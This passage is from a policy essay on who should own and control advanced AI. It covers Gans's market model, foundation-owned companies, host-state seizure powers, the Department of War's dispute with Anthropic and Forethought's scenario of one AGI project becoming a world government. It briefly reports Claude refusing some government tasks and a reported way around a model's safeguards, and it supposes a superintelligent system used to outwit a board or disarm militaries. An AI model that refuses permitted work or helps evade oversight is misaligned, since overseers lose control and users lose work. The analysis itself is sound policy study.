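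The Foundation's special shares should prevent a hostile takeover after that, but engineers whose own shares are falling may still leave for a less scrupulous competitor.

### Gans's model

In both histories, the need for money makes it hard to separate the effects of a weak purpose clause from those of an expensive technology. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) sets aside many of the practical difficulties. He assumes that AGI is possible, that its risks are real, that a safe version exists, and that some funders will give up profit to build it. He concludes that the developer they fund would still fail to control the harm.

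The model has a socially minded developer, a profit-seeking company and customers. The developer sells only safe AGI and wants people to use as little unrestricted AGI as possible, but it has to cover its costs. The company can sell safe or unrestricted AGI, and some customers will pay extra for the unrestricted version.

A hypothetical market shows how this works. Sixty customers would pay $10 for either the safe or the unrestricted version of an AGI. Another forty would pay $10 for the safe version and $16 for the unrestricted one. Ten more want only the unrestricted version and can afford $8. In this example, supplying the AGI costs nothing once it has been developed.

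| Who sells AGI | Safe price | Unrestricted price | Unrestricted users | Company's revenue | Developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | $10 | $16 | 40 | $1,240 | – |
| Developer alone | $10 | Not sold | 0 | – | $1,000 |
| Both, with the safe version free | $0 | $6 | 50 | $300 | $0 |

The company has more reason to win the race, because it can earn $1,240 by selling both versions, while the developer can earn only $1,000. If AGI costs $1,100 to develop, the company makes a profit but the developer needs a donation.

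If the developer still builds the technology first, it can keep the company out if the company expects to earn less than it would have to spend. Giving the safe version away could cut the company's revenue to $300, and the company would stay out if its costs were $1,100. Gans thinks it more likely that the company would still find it profitable to enter, and the second developer of a technology can often build it more cheaply than the first.

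Once the company has entered, the developer can do little good. If the developer keeps charging $10, the company slightly undercuts it on the safe version and still sells unrestricted AGI to forty people at $16. The most the developer can do without paying people is to give the safe version away. Those forty will then pay only $6 extra for the unrestricted one, so the company drops its price to $6. The ten customers who could not afford $16 can now buy it too, so the number of unrestricted users goes up.

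It could go further and pay people to use safe AGI. If the company responded by making unrestricted AGI free, the developer would have to offer $8 to win over the last ten customers. If everyone could claim the same payment, that would cost

110 × $8 = $880

with no revenue to set against it. The published paper calls the cost of minimising unrestricted use "prohibitive". The 2023 version, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, had put it more strongly, saying that the developer would have neither the incentive nor the ability. The later wording leaves open the possibility that an extremely rich funder could do it.

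### What would change Gans's result

Most of the result comes from two assumptions: somebody else can build unrestricted AGI, and no law stops them from selling it.

If the socially minded developer had a monopoly, nobody in the example would use unrestricted AGI. The MAGIC plan is meant to achieve roughly the same result worldwide, and both depend on enforcement.

A binding rule against unrestricted AGI would prevent the same harm without requiring a special owner. The profit-seeking company would sell the safe version to 100 people and earn $1,000, as the socially minded developer would. So if governments can enforce such a rule, a purpose clause adds no protection against this harm. It could still matter for harms that the rule's drafters didn't foresee, or for what happens to the profits.

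Public funding alone might not prevent the use of unrestricted AGI. A government could pay the $1,100 and help the developer win the race, which might keep the company out. But if the company entered anyway, fifty people would still use its unrestricted AGI despite the free, publicly funded model. Gans, in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, suggests that lasting safety would need a global effort run by governments. Under his model's assumptions, those governments would have to restrain competitors as well as fund a better one.

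The assumption that unrestricted AGI earns more may also be wrong. Many business customers would pay extra for a model that reliably stays within its limits. Anthropic, which talks about safety more than most of its competitors, had higher revenue than OpenAI last quarter. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic also seeks profits and may be selling more for other reasons.

The model also leaves out some ways a careful developer might help, such as publishing its safety methods, showing legislators that a strict rule is practical, or delaying the arrival of dangerous systems. Gans accepts that a socially minded developer might cause a delay but gives it little weight. If safety researchers could use an extra six months well, that delay might be the best reason to fund such a developer.

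### Companies owned by foundations

Two laboratories are a very small sample. Both relied on a large technology company for money, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without a public purpose. Foundations have controlled large companies in other industries for decades, and those companies have a better record.

The Elysian, a newsletter, cites the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the engineering company Bosch and The Guardian newspaper as examples of companies controlled by nonprofits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews the research and reports that foundation-owned companies are fairly profitable and seem to be socially valuable. They do best when the foundation's directors see themselves as real owners and keep some distance from the managers. OpenAI has little of that distance, because nine people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's.

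Novo Nordisk's ownership resembles OpenAI's. A Danish foundation holds about 28 per cent of the company's shares but 77 per cent of the votes. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, the chairman and six other directors left in a dispute with the foundation, whose own chairman took over as chair. The staff did not threaten to follow them. So a nonprofit can control a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the foundation used its control here to make the company more competitive, so the case doesn't show whether it would give up profit for the public.

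Bosch separates money from control more fully. Its charitable foundation has about 94 per cent of the shares and no votes, while a separate trust has 93 per cent of the votes and almost no claim on the profits. The trust therefore loses little or no income when it turns down profitable business. OpenAI could copy this by giving the Foundation's special shares to a second nonprofit with different directors and no other stake in the company.

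The comparison is somewhat biased toward foundations because their founders usually gave them companies that already made money and could fund their growth from profits. Neither Novo Nordisk nor Bosch had to raise $122 billion from outsiders in one round while making a loss, as OpenAI did in March 2026.

Novo Nordisk also sells medicines, and drug regulators prevent competitors from undercutting it with untested insulin. In the terms of Gans's model, regulators have already removed the unrestricted product from the market, so the foundation can insist on careful testing without losing customers to a company that skips it.

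## Whether the legal owner would really be in control

In early 2026 the US Department of War was running Anthropic's Claude models on its own systems. Anthropic owned the models, but it could not read what officials typed, alter the models or switch them off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms banned two uses, but it had no technical way to enforce the bans or check compliance.

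The Department depended on Anthropic in a different way, because a deployed model does not improve by itself and the Department needed Anthropic to train the next one. Models go out of date so quickly that controlling the next model by employing the researchers is probably worth more than having the weights of the current one, provided the researchers stay.

Suppliers have power too. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but Anthropic runs its models partly on Amazon's computers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that Amazon's cloud business warned US officials about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the Anthropic model that the government restricted in June. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. If the reports are right, Amazon had more influence over that model than nearly all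 of Anthropic's other shareholders.

### What a host state can do

A state can tax and regulate a company on its territory, and change the law if the company resists. It can also give itself the power to direct a company without taking ownership, as Britain did in April 2025. The Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, so Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed an act that let ministers order the company to buy materials and keep the furnaces running. The owner kept its shares, but anyone who disobeyed an order without a good excuse risked prison.

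A community interest company (CIC) would be no safer. Its asset lock restricts only what the company itself can do with its property. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after 30 days, but ministers can make new ones. Other state powers might help a CIC keep to its purpose. For example, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the sale of sensitive technology, which could stop a CIC from selling its weights to a hostile buyer.

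An international body would have the most legal protection. The UN's 1946 convention bars searches, seizures and direct taxes, and it also exempts goods the UN imports for official use from import restrictions. A new treaty body outside the UN would have to negotiate similar terms with its host country.

These immunities would not oblige anyone to sell chips or electricity to the body. They would not cover a private cloud provider that ran the system for it, or protect the body's employees from prosecution for acts outside their official work. Host states also sometimes break their promises. In 1988 the United States refused the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN in New York, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

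Immunity is weakest against a government willing to use force. In January 2026 Israeli crews demolished buildings in the East Jerusalem compound of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The UN said the compound was still protected, while Israel said the agency no longer operated there and had no immunity. Three months earlier the International Court of Justice had advised that Israel must respect the UN's immunities in the occupied territory. A court's opinion would be even less use to an AI developer, because a soldier who took its model weights could copy them before a court could hear the case.

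### Soft nationalisation

A government can also gain control of a company gradually, without buying shares or sending soldiers. Writers on AI policy call this "soft nationalisation". It works through several ordinary powers:

- **Procurement.** A government that buys a lot of AI can insist on its own terms, and can make its contractors insist on them too.
- **Export rules.** Officials can decide which foreign customers may buy a model or the chips to run it.
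- **Emergency production powers.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. President Biden also used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share their safety test results.
- **Security clearances.** A company needs cleared staff and buildings for classified work, and the government decides who gets clearance. Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting.

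The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will tighten its control of AI in stages. Officials would first demand information about models and data centres, then set conditions on training and release, and later bring the developers into military and intelligence work. The government would resort to outright seizure only if these steps failed or a crisis struck, for example if China made a breakthrough or the armed forces came to depend on a model whose owner might withdraw it.

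An executive order in June 2026 rejected compulsory licences but set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Some AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect them to take part, so the scheme may not be fully voluntary in practice.

China has stronger powers over its companies and, on this account, even less need to take them over. It can steer them through data rules, model registration and the allocation of computers, while a takeover might drive away the researchers who make them valuable. That would explain how Beijing can influence DeepSeek with such a small stake.

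The Cairo Review concludes that authority now matters more than ownership. This is true of who decides on a dangerous release, but ownership still determines who gets the profits, which shareholders keep under soft nationalisation. Because the government doesn't have to compensate them, it can acquire control cheaply, and officials can often do so without asking the legislature.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

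The dispute between the Department and Anthropic is the best test so far of whether an owner can refuse its host state. In July 2025 the Department agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. The Department held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

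On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

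Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave them up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he designated the company under two separate laws. The Department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 4 March one of Hegseth's under secretaries was still emailing Amodei to say they were very close to a deal.

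Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results. Judge Lin blocked the measures before her in March, and the administration removed the labels and let officials and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a fair hearing. The law in that case concerned sabotage by an adversary and did not let Hegseth order contractors to boycott the company. She left the Department free to end its contracts and buy AI elsewhere.

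The other law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. They noted that Claude had refused some tasks for government users. In one case, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

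The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

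Supporters of the Department, such as Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, say it cannot rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else, but a poor one for forbidding its contractors to use Claude in unrelated work. Seventeen former security officials argue that Hegseth announced his decision first and found reasons later. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also fear that developers will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Department dislikes can lead to a designation.

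So far neither side has got what it wanted. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Department as a customer. The Department can still get AI without those limits from other companies, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the court that the measures might cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, but it earned $17 billion in the third quarter alone. A CIC that relied on one ministry for most of its income would probably have had to give in.

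The Department had other suppliers, so it could stop using Anthropic. If Anthropic had been the only developer of frontier AI, Hegseth would have had much more reason to carry out his threat to compel the company.

### The danger of one dominant project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen if one AGI project got far ahead of everyone else. By default, the project's governing board would decide what the AGI should do when its written rules are unclear. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other military power. It would in effect be a world government, sharing power only if it chose to.

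An AI project could become powerful enough to rule only if AI progress were very fast, continued for a long time and stayed within that project. If rivals caught up in a few months, the project would never have that much power. Forethought holds its conclusions weakly and says only that nobody can rule this scenario out.

Forethought thinks a company is the owner least likely to become a world government, because its host state has an army and can monitor the company and take it over. A national project has no state above it, though other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be harder to restrain from outside, because it could include the countries that make that equipment.

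Even so, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, whose members could restrain each other if one became authoritarian. It thinks company law was never designed to govern political power, and a chief executive with a superintelligent AI might outwit the board or ignore it. It also thinks the host government would probably seize a company on the verge of AGI and hastily organise a national project without allies.

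A coalition is therefore safer only if its internal checks work. A member that physically held the whole system could ignore the coalition's votes, so the divided weights and shared off-switches in Forethought's earlier plan matter more than its voting rules.

Forethought is less worried about leaving most countries out. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by ten eight times over. Moving from hundreds of millions to everyone multiplies it by ten only about once more. The nine countries in Forethought's plan have about 760 million people, so

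8.2 billion ÷ 760 million ≈ 11

This may be a reasonable way to compare the variety of moral views a project would represent, which is Forethought's concern here. But it is a poor measure of how many people would be protected from abuse, because the other 7.4 billion would have no vote.

### The danger of several private owners

Several competing companies are less likely to produce a single ruler, but they may race each other and escape public control. Competition stops any one company from dictating to the military, but it also makes it hard for one company to restrain the military. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers, none of which had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. A company can also move its training abroad, publish its model's weights or tell regulators about a dangerous model too late for them to act.

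David Sacks, the former Trump adviser who warned against nationalisation, is more worried about what he calls "Central Government AI". The Anthropic dispute partly supports him, because a government that owned Claude could have removed both limits itself.

Supporters of public ownership reply that unelected people such as Elon Musk already have this kind of power, and Schneier and Sanders would divide a public system between several authorities. Soft nationalisation strengthens their reply because it shows private ownership does not keep the government out. With a public system, Congress could at least state openly in law who may use it and for what. But that would help only if Congress and the courts were willing to enforce the law against a president who ignored it.

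### The six models compared

| Owner | Who could seize the system | Who could misuse it | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned companies | The host state | Founders, managers and customers | The host state, courts and staff |
| A state | Anyone who gained control of the government | Ministers, the army and security agencies | Courts, legislators, voters and other states |
| Private companies with a public stake | The host state | Managers, and officials if the public's shares carry enough votes | Courts, other shareholders and a regulator independent of the fund |
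| A CIC | The British state, or a buyer if the company failed | Directors, members and customers | Ministers, courts and, for misconduct, the CIC Regulator |
| The United Nations | The host state, by breaking its treaty promises | Managers, or a majority of member governments | Other members, by voting or withholding money and chips |
| A group of states | The member with most of the computers | The largest member, or several acting together | Other members, if they have vetoes or hold part of the weights |

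The table leaves out thieves because they threaten every owner. Most rows also leave out staff, although a mass resignation could weaken any of the six owners.

In five of the six rows, the government most likely to seize the system is the one with the computers on its territory. The location of the data centres may therefore matter more than the owner's legal form. Spreading them across several countries, as Bostrom suggests, would make the system harder to seize, but also harder to shut down if it were dangerous.
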